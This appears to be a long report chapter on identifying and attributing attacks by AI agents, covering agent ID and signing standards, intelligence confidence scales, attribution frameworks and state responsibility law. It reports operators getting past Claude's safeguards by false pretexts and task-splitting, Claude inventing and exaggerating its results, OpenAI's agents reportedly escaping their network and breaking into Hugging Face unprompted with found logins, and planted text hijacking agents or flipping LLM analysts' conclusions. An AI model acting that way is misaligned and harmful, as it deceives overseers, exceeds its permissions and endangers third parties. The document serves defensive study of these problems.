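In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed a scheme in which the company that runs an agent for its user, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, generates an ID whenever the user starts a new instance. One part of the ID identifies the system and another identifies the instance. The company adds or links to other information, such as known incidents and the IDs of any agents that the instance created. The company signs the ID and sends it with each request the agent makes to an outside service.

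The service then has to check that nobody altered the ID in transit, that the named company issued it, and that it belongs to the agent making the request. The last check matters because an attacker could copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies, and each makes scam calls through a telephone service. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, police follow the links between IDs back to the original agent and its user. According to the paper, tracing IP addresses might lead to the same person even without IDs, so IDs might only save time. They would help more in an attack from disposable machines, whose IP addresses may no longer be traceable to the attacker by the time anyone investigates.

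Users can break the links between IDs by manually copying text from one session into another, as BOSSAI's operator did. The paper also has no procedure for revoking an ID, saying only that everyone who can see a compromised ID should ideally learn of the compromise. It recommends limited experiments, for example by services that let AI systems make payments. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in its November update that such frameworks were at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale.

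### Permission signed by the user

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) starts with the user instead of the AI company. It builds on OpenID Connect, which lets people use one account to log in to many websites.

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token identifying them.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider, and a second token describes the agent.
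3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it.
4. The agent presents its tokens to a service, which verifies them with the identity provider before granting access.

The delegation token can also include an address where services report what the agent did. Investigators would then have another log to compare with the victim's.

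*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a similar proposal, includes a sample token in which "user_456" gives an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4 permission to read and draft email and to view a calendar. The token lasts 24 hours and identifies the instance of the assistant. An investigator who found such a token in a log would know which model provider to contact and could ask the token's issuer who user_456 was.

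Parts of this design are already in use. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, note that the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, relies mainly on OAuth, the permission system that OpenID Connect extends. But according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the protocol now identifies an agent by a web address that the agent's own side controls. This is enough to recognise the same agent again, but not to establish who runs it.

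### Signed web requests

Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their IP addresses or by the names they give themselves, which anyone can copy. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a replacement called Web Bot Auth. The current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google.

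The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request, and the signature covers the website's name, the signature's validity period and the address of the keys. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then use the key address to log, slow or block the agent. Since this address stays the same when the agent moves to another machine, an honest operator can remain recognisable on disposable infrastructure.

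According to the draft, a valid signature gives no information about who operates the agent. An operator can also abandon an address and set up another. The protocol doesn't try to prevent this because it is meant for honest clients. The address gives investigators another account to trace, that of whoever registered the domain or rents the server behind it.

The draft has no way to revoke a key either. If someone steals one, the owner removes it from the published list, but websites keep accepting it until their saved copies of the list expire, which takes a day in the draft's example. The simplest permitted signature also covers only the website, not the page requested, so someone who intercepts a request can reuse its signature elsewhere on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

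Websites have begun to use these signatures before the standard is finished. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare already checks them for the sites it protects, and the working group was due to submit its specifications by 30 April 2026. Meunier and Major were still revising their draft in August, and the working group's version replaced it soon afterwards. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card with an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Operators would write these cards themselves, so a dishonest operator could enter false details.

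### Workload identity for short-lived machines

Companies that run their own software in the cloud already have to identify machines that last only minutes. They may start and stop thousands of programs a day, too many for anyone to hand each one a password. Many standards engineers now want to identify AI agents the same way, as programs rather than users. One reason, given in *AI Identity* (2026), is that an agent's behaviour can't prove its identity, because it may act differently each time it gets the same prompt.

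The main standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, and the software that implements it is SPIRE. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes SPIRE as a central server that issues identities and a helper program that runs on every host machine. The helper first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud company or a security chip. When a new program starts, the helper uses the operating system or container software to identify it. If the result matches an entry an administrator has registered, the program gets a certificate with a name such as spiffe://example.com/booking-agent. The certificate expires quickly and SPIRE renews it while the program runs, so administrators seldom need to revoke one.

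Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, according to *AIP* (2026), which proposes an alternative designed for agents. *AIP* argues that SPIFFE takes too long to issue certificates to short-lived agents. The delay might matter for an agent that lives for a second but hardly for one that lives ten minutes, and *Federating Trust Perimeters* treats short-lived programs as the problem SPIRE solves. *AIP*'s stronger criticism is that SPIFFE identifies programs within an organisation's own infrastructure. A hospital, for example, has no reason to trust certificates from a stranger's server.

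Another IETF group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), is developing identities that work across systems. Its architecture was still a draft in July 2026, according to the references in *SoulAuth* (2026). A separate draft on AI agents adds a credential that names both the agent and its owner, which an investigator would want to know. But *AIP* notes that this credential works between two parties, not along a chain of agents, so it would fit poorly with a swarm whose members pass work to one another.

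| Proposal | Who issues the identity | What they sign | Who checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | The company running the agent | The ID and linked information | The service the agent contacts | No procedure yet |
| Delegation tokens | An identity provider and the user | The user's identity, the agent's identity and its permissions | The service, with the identity provider | Expiry, or the user withdraws it |
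| Web Bot Auth | The agent's provider, for itself | Each web request | The website, or a company protecting it | Expiry, or the provider removes the key |
| SPIFFE | The organisation running the program | A short-lived certificate | Other programs that trust the same issuer | Expiry |

### What NIST is doing

The US standards agency NIST is planning a project to show companies how to use these standards with AI agents. Booth and colleagues opened it in February 2026 with a concept paper, in which they ask how to issue and revoke agents' keys and how to tie an agent's action to a person's approval so that nobody can deny it later. The first phase covers only agents within businesses and excludes "external agents from untrusted sources", which would include attackers' agents.

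The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk on 10 November. The talk still described the demonstration project as planned, and the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists it as soliciting comments. (The page belongs to NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, and now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covered the principles such systems should follow.

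PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government did not yet have a unified way to establish the identities of its own AI agents across agencies.

### An agent that lives ten minutes

Suppose a freight company called Fenwick uses an agent to read its customs forms on a port's website. The port has already agreed with Fenwick to trust certificates from Fenwick's identity server.

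| Time | What happens | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Fenwick starts a cloud machine. Its identity server checks the machine and the agent, then issues a ten-minute certificate | At Fenwick: instance 7f3, working for Dana Reid |
| 09:01 | The agent shows its certificate to the port, which returns a token for reading Fenwick's forms until 09:10 | At the port: a token for Fenwick, instance 7f3 |
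| 09:03 | The agent requests a form. The port checks the token and checks that the caller has the certificate's private key | At the port: the time, the form, Fenwick, instance 7f3 |
| 09:10 | Fenwick deletes the machine, and the certificate and token expire | Nothing new |

A month later, the port discovers that instance 7f3 also tried to open other companies' forms. The machine is gone and its IP address may belong to somebody else, but the port's log names Fenwick, and Fenwick's log names Reid. Investigators need only one outside company to have kept its records: Fenwick, which the port already deals with.

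Combining a certificate for identity with a narrow token for permission resembles the design in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026). That design also ties the token to a sealed area of the machine's processor, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't reuse the token.

### Attackers who carry no ID

Agent IDs could help investigators even if attackers don't use them. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper proposes discouraging agents from operating without IDs. Services can slow down unidentified agents, and governments can require IDs for large financial transactions. Most honest agents would then identify themselves, leaving investigators with fewer unidentified agents to search.

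If honest agents carry IDs, a service has fewer unidentified visits to search for attacks, especially if it can tell agents from people. Suppose a website gets a million visits a day, 900,000 from people and 100,000 from agents, and ten of the agents' visits are attacks. If 90 per cent of the honest agents' visits carry an ID and the attacks don't, the number of unidentified agent visits falls from 100,000 to about 10,000, and the share that are attacks rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the website can't tell agents from people, it has to search all visits without an ID, and their number falls only from 1,000,000 to about 910,000.

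Websites are not good at telling agents from humans. Chan and colleagues (2025) describe CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, as unreliable. Meunier and Major warn that a website can learn nothing about a sender from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is automated. Chan and colleagues suggest a separate entrance for agents, with higher rate limits to give honest agents a reason to use it. An attacker could still use the human entrance at human speed. That limit would hamper a mass campaign but not a spy with one target.

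Many break-ins also never reach a service that would ask for an ID. The owner who left the marimo notebook open to the internet would have been unlikely to add an identity check. Web Bot Auth covers only web requests, so it wouldn't apply when an agent logs in to a server by other means, as the agent in that intrusion did next.

IDs might help more if the services attackers depend on, such as telephone networks and companies that rent out sandboxes, refused agents without an ID. An attacker would then have to find another supplier or give a name. But even thorough checks on Modal's customers wouldn't have revealed whose agents had taken over one customer's sandbox.

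Accidents are the easiest case for agent IDs because an honest operator has no reason to hide. If Chocron and colleagues' badly configured price-monitoring agent had carried an ID, the company it was overwhelming could have contacted the operator within minutes. But even an honest operator's ID can fail when an agent escapes. OpenAI's agents left its network by a route nobody had intended, so a signature that OpenAI added at the usual exit would never have reached Hugging Face.

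### Stolen credentials and hijacked agents

Once services rely on IDs, stealing one becomes more attractive. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn of false accusations against people who lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed, and conclude that an ID probably shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation.

In its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, NIST says people are making theft easier by giving agents their own logins or long-lived keys. Anyone who finds such a key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

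Short-lived credentials are the simplest defence. The 14 working Hugging Face logins that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset would have been useless if they had expired within an hour. NIST also recommends proof of possession, which requires the caller to sign with a key as well as present the token, so a copied token fails without the key. An intruder who controls the machine while the agent is running could still sign with the key, and the record would identify the victim as the caller. But the record would also show when and on which machine the misuse took place, which a stolen password doesn't.

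Hijacking is harder to prevent because it doesn't require a false credential. If planted text leads Fenwick's agent to steal other companies' forms, the agent's certificate and signature are still genuine. *Binding Agent ID* can prove that the agent ran its registered code, but this doesn't reveal the hijacking, because planted text changes what the agent reads, not its code.

Narrow permissions limit the damage, since a token for Fenwick's forms shouldn't open anyone else's. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a trusted third party could inspect an agent's history for planted instructions and certify it as clean, although the inspector would then see everything the agent had handled. After a hijacking, the ID would at least let investigators quickly find the agent's owner, who may have the log containing the planted text.

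### Shell companies and open services

An attacker could also register under a name that can't be traced to them. Web Bot Auth requires only a web address, which is cheap to replace. A registry that demanded company documents would make this harder, but a shell company can have genuine documents and a hidden owner. Identity checks on cloud customers have the same weakness.

Issuers of agent IDs may not check registrants well. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One study found that sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites it had not. Dishonest sites presumably had the most to gain from a certificate, and attackers would have a similar reason to seek out the least careful issuer of agent IDs.

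Registration would still take attackers time and money, since they would have to set up shell companies, and using the same one twice would link two attacks. Operators might also hesitate to lend an ID, because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. But even a real company's name may not be enough to identify the attacker. Integrity Technology Group's brand on Raptor Train's control panel, for example, was good evidence of who had made the panel but not of who used it.

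Public libraries, government information pages and sites for sharing text or data exist partly so that strangers can use them, so requiring IDs would defeat their purpose. OpenAI's agents sent their commands through this sort of service. If one paste site required IDs, it would lose its anonymous users, and attackers could move to another. Chan and colleagues accept this limit, and wrote in 2024 that agents without IDs should still be able to use services, even if more slowly.

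People who run their own agents have no AI company to issue them an ID, so strict rules could lock them out or force them to use a company's service. The 2024 paper suggests a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website security certificates automatically. That would keep access open, but Let's Encrypt certificates show only that someone controls a web address, and an equivalent for agents would probably reveal just as little about who runs them.

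### Privacy and the power of the issuer

An ID that an agent carries between sites works much like a tracking cookie. If an agent shops, books doctor's appointments and searches the web for its user under one ID, others could work out from the record who the user is and what they want. Attackers could use leaked records to choose valuable targets, and advertisers or political campaigners could try to influence the agent. A government could force an AI company to reveal who was using a particular agent, which would endanger whistleblowers and critics.

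The proposals address privacy in several ways. Meunier and Major advise that keys should represent a company or a role, never an individual, and that operators should replace them regularly. South and colleagues describe credentials that disclose only what a service needs. For instance, an agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. Chocron and colleagues avoid the problem with a canary, which doesn't require anyone to register or continuously expose an identity.

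Anonymous credentials help with attribution only if somebody can undo the anonymity. Otherwise, they protect attackers as well as whistleblowers. But if an intermediary can identify the holders, everyone's privacy depends on how well it guards its records and which governments it obeys. Requiring a court order, or splitting the information between two bodies, would reduce the risk of abuse but not remove it.

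An issuer could also refuse to give people IDs, or learn a great deal about them. South and colleagues acknowledge that a central identity provider raises concerns about centralised logging, and that credentials which services can check without contacting the issuer would reduce those concerns. Some designs have no central issuer. Decentralised identifiers, a web standard, let an agent have a unique identity without relying on one company's system, but *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that they don't verify that the agent has legal authority to act, or that nobody has modified it since it got its credentials. Limiting an issuer's power over registrants also limits what an investigator can learn about them from its IDs.

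Countries would also have to decide whose issuers to trust. A government could order an issuer under its control to give the government's hackers convincing false identities, and a foreign victim would have no easy way to check them. But those identities would carry the issuer's signature, so anyone who exposed one as false would have a lead to the government. A careful intelligence service would therefore probably prefer to steal an ID from a company in another country.

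## How analysts express confidence in an attribution

An attacker can steal or plant almost any single piece of evidence, including a valid signature, so investigators usually end up with a judgement instead of proof. A government deciding whether to accuse another state needs to know how likely that judgement is to be right and how good the evidence is, which US intelligence agencies treat as separate questions.

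### Probability and confidence

American analysts follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts who express a probability in words have to use a fixed scale:

| Probability | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable |
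| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain |

Confidence describes how well a judgement is supported by its logic, the amount and quality of the source material, and the analysts' understanding of the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence. Someone with a bent coin they have never tossed might also say 50 per cent, but with low confidence.

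Readers easily confuse a confidence level with a degree of likelihood, so analysts should not put both in the same sentence. They might write that a group very likely works for a foreign army, then say in the next sentence that their confidence is moderate because most of the evidence comes from one server.

Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. In a paper from the National Intelligence University, written in about 2019, a hypothetical analyst thinks that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow but has low confidence in that judgement. The paper calls this nonsensical, presumably because evidence too weak to trust can't justify near certainty.

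According to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*, people disagree about whether likelihood terms suit attribution, because those terms were meant for events that may or may not happen. An attack has already happened, and a given group either did it or didn't. The terms still make sense if the probability describes what the analyst knows.

Directive 203 doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. The National Intelligence University found that agencies mostly agreed on the three levels but not on the criteria for them. All of them gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered how hard the question was, how many assumptions the analysts had made, or whether somebody might be deceiving them. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in most assessments.

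ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution reserves high confidence for cases in which the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt and no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and only circumstantial evidence supports any alternative. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps. The wording resembles legal standards of proof, but analysts don't have to follow a court's rules of evidence.

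Private companies can define the levels as they like. The security company Sophos has high confidence when several good sources agree, its analysis has few gaps and assumptions, and it thinks deception is unlikely. It has moderate confidence when the information is credible and plausible but not well enough corroborated. A full copy of an operator's computer might leave no reasonable alternative, which would justify high confidence under ODNI's guide, but it might not under Sophos's definition because it is a single source.

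### How analysts build a case

The 2013 Diamond Model describes each step of an intrusion by its adversary, infrastructure, capability (such as malware) and victim. Analysts use one of these to find the others. For example, a piece of malware may contain a server's address, and that server's traffic may reveal more victims. The model doesn't rank the four. Attacks by agents make several of them weaker evidence at once, because the infrastructure changes constantly, many operators share the same capabilities, and the agent may choose the victims.

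The Q Model, which Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan published in 2015, divides an investigation into tactical, operational and strategic questions. Tactical questions concern the technical details of the incident, operational questions concern the campaign and the group behind it, and strategic questions concern who is responsible and why it matters. The model gives politics more weight than the other methods here, since Rid and Buchanan argue that the stakes for a government affect how much effort it puts into attribution. A state with good intelligence sources can also answer strategic questions that investigators can't answer from the victim's logs.

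The Admiralty System rates a source's past reliability with a letter from A to F and the credibility of each piece of information with a number from 1 to 6. Information that independent sources have confirmed gets a 1. A normally reliable source can still pass on something doubtful, so the two grades can differ widely.

Mandiant, which Google now owns, avoids naming groups too early. It clusters related intrusions mainly by the servers, tools and working methods that connect them, and gives each cluster a label such as UNC6508, where UNC stands for "uncategorised". If it later finds enough overlap with a known group, it merges the two. It tracked the SolarWinds hackers as UNC2452 from December 2020 and merged them with the Russian group APT29 in April 2022, a year after the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

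Unit 42 combines several of these methods. Wilhoit and Falcone, in *From clusters to actors*, presented its framework at a conference in September 2025. Unit 42 sorts activity into three levels:

1. An activity cluster usually needs at least two related events, such as two banks that received the same malicious file. Analysts don't need to know who was responsible.
2. A temporary threat group needs good evidence that a single actor is behind the activity. Unit 42 normally watches the activity for at least six months and maps it with the Diamond Model.
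3. A named threat actor needs high confidence, several reliable sources and multiple items for each of the four parts of the Diamond Model.

Unit 42 gives each type of evidence a default Admiralty grade, which analysts can change. Data from its own sensors gets an A, the top grade for reliability. An IP address starts at 4 for credibility, or "doubtfully true", because an address can host many unrelated services and change hands quickly. Analysts can raise the grade if, for instance, the address is written into malware that is still contacting it. A review board checks the findings before a group moves up a level.

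These rules suit groups that last for years, but some of them fit agents badly. Unit 42 regards malware fingerprints and TTPs as generally more persistent than addresses, which is less true when an agent carries out the attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for only five days, so nobody could have watched them for six months. Before the two companies compared evidence, the intrusion would probably have qualified as, at most, an activity cluster with an unknown motive. Unit 42 does allow faster promotion when analysts have an unusually large amount of good data, such as Acronis got when it found the BOSSAI operator's server.

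| Method | What it is for | Evidence it weights most |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond Model | Connecting the parts of an intrusion | No fixed ranking; connections between the four parts |
| Q Model | Organising the whole investigation | Technical, operational and political evidence together |
| Admiralty System | Grading individual pieces of information | A source's record and independent confirmation |
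| Mandiant's clusters | Tracking activity before naming a group | Overlapping servers, tools and methods |
| Unit 42's framework | Deciding when to name a group | Its own sensor data and distinctive tools and procedures |

TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* also scores evidence, tests for bias and has a temporary stage before the company names a group. No binding standard requires firms to follow these practices. Unit 42 has adopted the US intelligence agencies' vocabulary, but nobody can penalise a company that uses "high confidence" for something weaker. Readers can compare two firms' statements only if both firms explain what their terms mean.

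### An invented example

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an analyst's mind. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspected group carried out the attack than if somebody else did.

Suppose that someone breaks into a ministry, and that from the ministry's history an analyst puts the chance that Group X did it at 20 per cent. That is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The attacker's TTPs match Group X's. If such a match occurs in 60 per cent of Group X's attacks and 3 per cent of other attacks, the likelihood ratio is 20:

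0.25 × 20 = 5, and 5 ÷ (5 + 1) ≈ 83%

Now suppose that imitation is cheap, as Balassone and colleagues' experiment suggests, and that 30 per cent of other attacks would match too. The ratio falls to 2:

0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 33%

Investigators then get a record from a model provider showing that the agent ran under an account Group X had used before. If this record is 50 times more probable when Group X is responsible, the result is

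0.5 × 50 = 25, and 25 ÷ (25 + 1) ≈ 96%

The judgement has gone from "very likely" down to "unlikely" and up to "almost certain" on ODNI's scale. All these numbers are invented, and analysts seldom have measured ratios to put into the formula.

The example also shows how confidence differs from probability. An analyst who doesn't know how common imitation is might put the ratio for the TTP match anywhere between 2 and 20. The match alone would then support any probability from 33 to 83 per cent, so confidence should be low. Adding the account record narrows the range to between 96 and 99.6 per cent, so the uncertainty about imitation hardly affects the answer.

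The account is now the weak point. An attacker who had stolen Group X's login would leave the same record, and if such theft were common enough to cut the ratio from 50 to 5, the probability would fall to 71 per cent. The starting estimate also matters, since an analyst who began at 5 per cent instead of 20 would reach only 84 per cent with the same two pieces of evidence and the ratio still at 50.

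Counting evidence twice can distort an estimate just as much. Suppose two security firms both report the TTP match, but one copied the other. An analyst who assumed that the reports were independent and that the TTPs were hard to imitate would multiply the odds by 20 twice and get 99 per cent instead of 83. This is why the Admiralty System reserves its best credibility grade for information that independent sources have confirmed.

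### Anthropic's case against China

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage, and said it had high confidence in this attribution. The full account, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002 and presents its link to the Chinese state as a fact, without giving a confidence level.

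Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and dividing the attacks into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

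Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. Requests arrived at several per second for long periods, which a person could not have managed by typing. Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of activity, but it doesn't explain how it calculated it.

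The account has much more detail about how the attacks worked than about who was behind them:

| Level | What Anthropic published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The kinds of tools and servers the group used | IP addresses, domains, file hashes |
| Account | That it had banned several accounts | How the customers registered, paid and logged in |
| Operator | The false story about security firms; signs that the group passed its access on to other teams | Names, aliases, locations |
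| Sponsor | That the group was Chinese and state-sponsored | Any grounds for saying so |

The published evidence makes espionage plausible. Targeting a mix of government agencies and technology companies suits an intelligence service, and so does handing over access once the first team has what it wants. Nothing published points to China in particular, and the group mostly used open-source tools that anyone can download. The evidence Anthropic published would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for China against another capable state.

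Anthropic probably had much better evidence than this, since as the model provider it could see the group's account records and prompts. It may have withheld these to avoid teaching attackers how it had caught them, and it says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and the affected organisations. But outsiders can't judge how strong the private evidence is, so readers learn from the phrase "high confidence" only how sure Anthropic was.

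Investigators would have needed to check even complete logs, because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have stolen logins that didn't work. An investigator who trusted its notes would overstate what the group had stolen.

Outside researchers mainly doubted how autonomous and how new the attacks were. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, head of the security company Phobos Group, who didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, thought the attackers hadn't invented anything new. The article also questions how useful automation is if so few of the attacks succeeded.

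The doubts about autonomy weakened less than a year later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Nobody quoted in the article disputed that the group was Chinese, but this doesn't independently confirm the attribution, because they had no published evidence on that point to examine.

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington denied responsibility, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre. He said tracing such attacks was complicated and accused Washington of using the issue to "smear and slander" China. He named no other culprit, and Anthropic had published no evidence about the sponsor for China to rebut.

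Al Habtoor Research Centre and Ars Technica both take the attribution from Anthropic and add no evidence of their own, so counting them as further sources would repeat the double-counting mistake. Independent confirmation would have to come from someone who has other evidence, such as a victim with its own logs or a government with intercepted conversations.

### When executives choose the wording

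A published statement can also sound less sure than the analysts were. In February 2026 Unit 42 described a group that had broken into government and critical infrastructure organisations in 37 countries. It called the group TGR-STA-1030, its label for a temporary group with a suspected state sponsor, and gave its location only as "Asia". Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had connected the group to Beijing and that the researchers were confident of the connection (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, 2026).

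The two sources said that executives at Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, had ordered the change because they feared retaliation against staff in China or against clients. China had banned the company's software the month before. Palo Alto called the suggestion that the wording was related to China's procurement rules "speculative and false", and said it had chosen the language that would best inform and protect governments.

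Unit 42's own rules offer a partial alternative explanation, since a temporary group is one that it isn't ready to name. But its published account still contained hints of a link to China. The hackers worked in a time zone that includes China, and they focused on the Czech government after the country's president met the Dalai Lama. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Reuters that similar activity was part of campaigns linked to China.

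US intelligence analysts are not supposed to let politics shape their assessments, and ODNI has an ombuds office for complaints about political influence. Company analysts have no equivalent outside protection. Thomas Rid told Reuters that naming names had always carried risks, especially for companies with local staff. If firms avoid naming some countries because of these risks, anyone who estimates a starting probability by counting published attributions will set it too low for those countries.

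### Language models as analysts

Agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them, so companies have a reason to let language models do some of the analysis. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports about hacking groups, which averaged about 3,000 words each. Earlier studies had reported high scores, but mostly on single sentences or paragraphs.

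Without examples or extra training, the models identified the responsible group in 87 to 89 per cent of cases. They did worse when they had to recall facts about a group from its name and a short description, getting the country right 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Worked examples often didn't help, and with them Mistral's score for countries fell from 78 to 64 per cent.

Mezzi and colleagues describe the models as inconsistent and overconfident. To measure consistency, they asked the same questions ten times with settings that should have made the answers identical. The overall scores still varied slightly, with a widest interval of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an average score can hide larger changes in the answers about individual groups.

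The evidence about confidence comes only from GPT-4o because the other models didn't provide the necessary data. The researchers compared the probability GPT-4o assigned to its answers with how often those answers were right. When it identified a group's country, the average gap was 19 percentage points, and this rose to 38 when it had examples to learn from. The measure counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, so it shows that the model's confidence was unreliable but not necessarily too high.

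These models are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and the more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol on the same collection of reports. The models found most of the correct groups, vulnerabilities and techniques, but only 5 to 32 per cent of their answers were correct, although they typically claimed 80 to 90 per cent confidence or more. The more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol was no better calibrated than the others.

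Only 1.2 per cent of the models' wrong answers had no support in the text. About two thirds were background mentions, such as another group that the report's author had included for comparison. A further fifth were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key, so the scoring somewhat understated the models' performance.

When Qian added a single sentence with a false attribution to reports, the models reversed their high-confidence answers in at least 95.6 per cent of the 45 cases tested. The models' task was to extract what a report said, so following a false sentence is not quite the same as weighing evidence badly. But the result is worrying for attribution, because anyone who can get a false claim into a report that such a system reads can probably change its answer, which is much easier than imitating another group's attack.

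Repeating a question gave a more useful signal than asking the model how sure it was. Qian ran each extraction five times and counted how often each answer recurred. For DeepSeek, half of the group names in the most consistent 30 per cent were correct, compared with about a third overall. Qian recommends using these consistency scores to decide what people should check first, and never as proof.

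Both studies gave the models existing reports. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 11 models on investigating 370 simulated cases from raw logs, some with incomplete records or shorter retention periods. On average, the models gathered enough evidence for 44.3 per cent of the attack actions that the logs could have revealed, but the records they formally cited supported only 25 per cent. The models therefore often found evidence without citing it, which would make their conclusions hard for a human reviewer to check. The benchmark does not test whether models can identify the attacker.

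Connecting separate attacks to one campaign is also difficult, and this is the step Unit 42 and Mandiant begin with. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a test that spreads one campaign's attacks across many agents. Language models did little better than chance at judging which sessions belonged together. A simpler method that compares tool use, timing and traces of the prompts ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one 82 per cent of the time. That result comes from the researchers' own simulated data, and even this method would create many false links if an analyst compared thousands of sessions.

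Some systems do name a culprit. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a set of agents that extract the techniques, malware and dates from an analyst's question, search a library of threat reports, and then name the most probable group and explain why. If the library has nothing relevant, another agent searches the web. The paper reports that the system's answers were consistent and its explanations agreed with experts' reasoning.

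As its paper defines it, the attribution system AURA must choose from the known groups, and it gives a written justification instead of a probability. A Mandiant analyst who saw an unfamiliar attacker could open a new UNC cluster and wait for more evidence. Given the same attack, AURA would have to name a known group, and could write a persuasive explanation for that choice.

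## When an attack can be attributed to a state

Analysts who are almost certain which people ran an attack still have to establish whether a state is legally responsible for their actions. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for this in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom.

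A state is responsible only if the conduct counts as its own and breaches an obligation it owes to another state. The breach can be harder to show, because many intrusions only copy files, and most international lawyers don't consider peacetime spying unlawful in itself. A ministry might prove that a foreign intelligence service stole its emails and still have no legal claim.

Governments often blame each other in public without meeting these tests. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) calls this political attribution. On its own, it can't justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to another state's wrongful act.

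### Organs, contractors and criminals

Article 4 makes a state responsible for its organs, which include its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Under Article 7, this holds even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. If a military hacker uses official equipment to shut down another country's power grid without permission, the state is still responsible. Article 5 adds companies and others that the law empowers to do government work, such as an internet provider required to carry out surveillance.

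Article 8 covers everyone else who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The instructions can be brief, but they have to relate to the specific operation. Direction means guiding the operation while it is under way.

The meaning of control comes mainly from a 1986 case in which Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, a rebel force. The International Court of Justice found that the United States was not responsible for the contras' violations merely because it had financed, organised and equipped them, chosen targets and planned their operations as a whole. Responsibility required "effective control" of the specific operation in which a violation occurred. Chen and colleagues interpret this as control from start to finish, including the power to make the operation fail.

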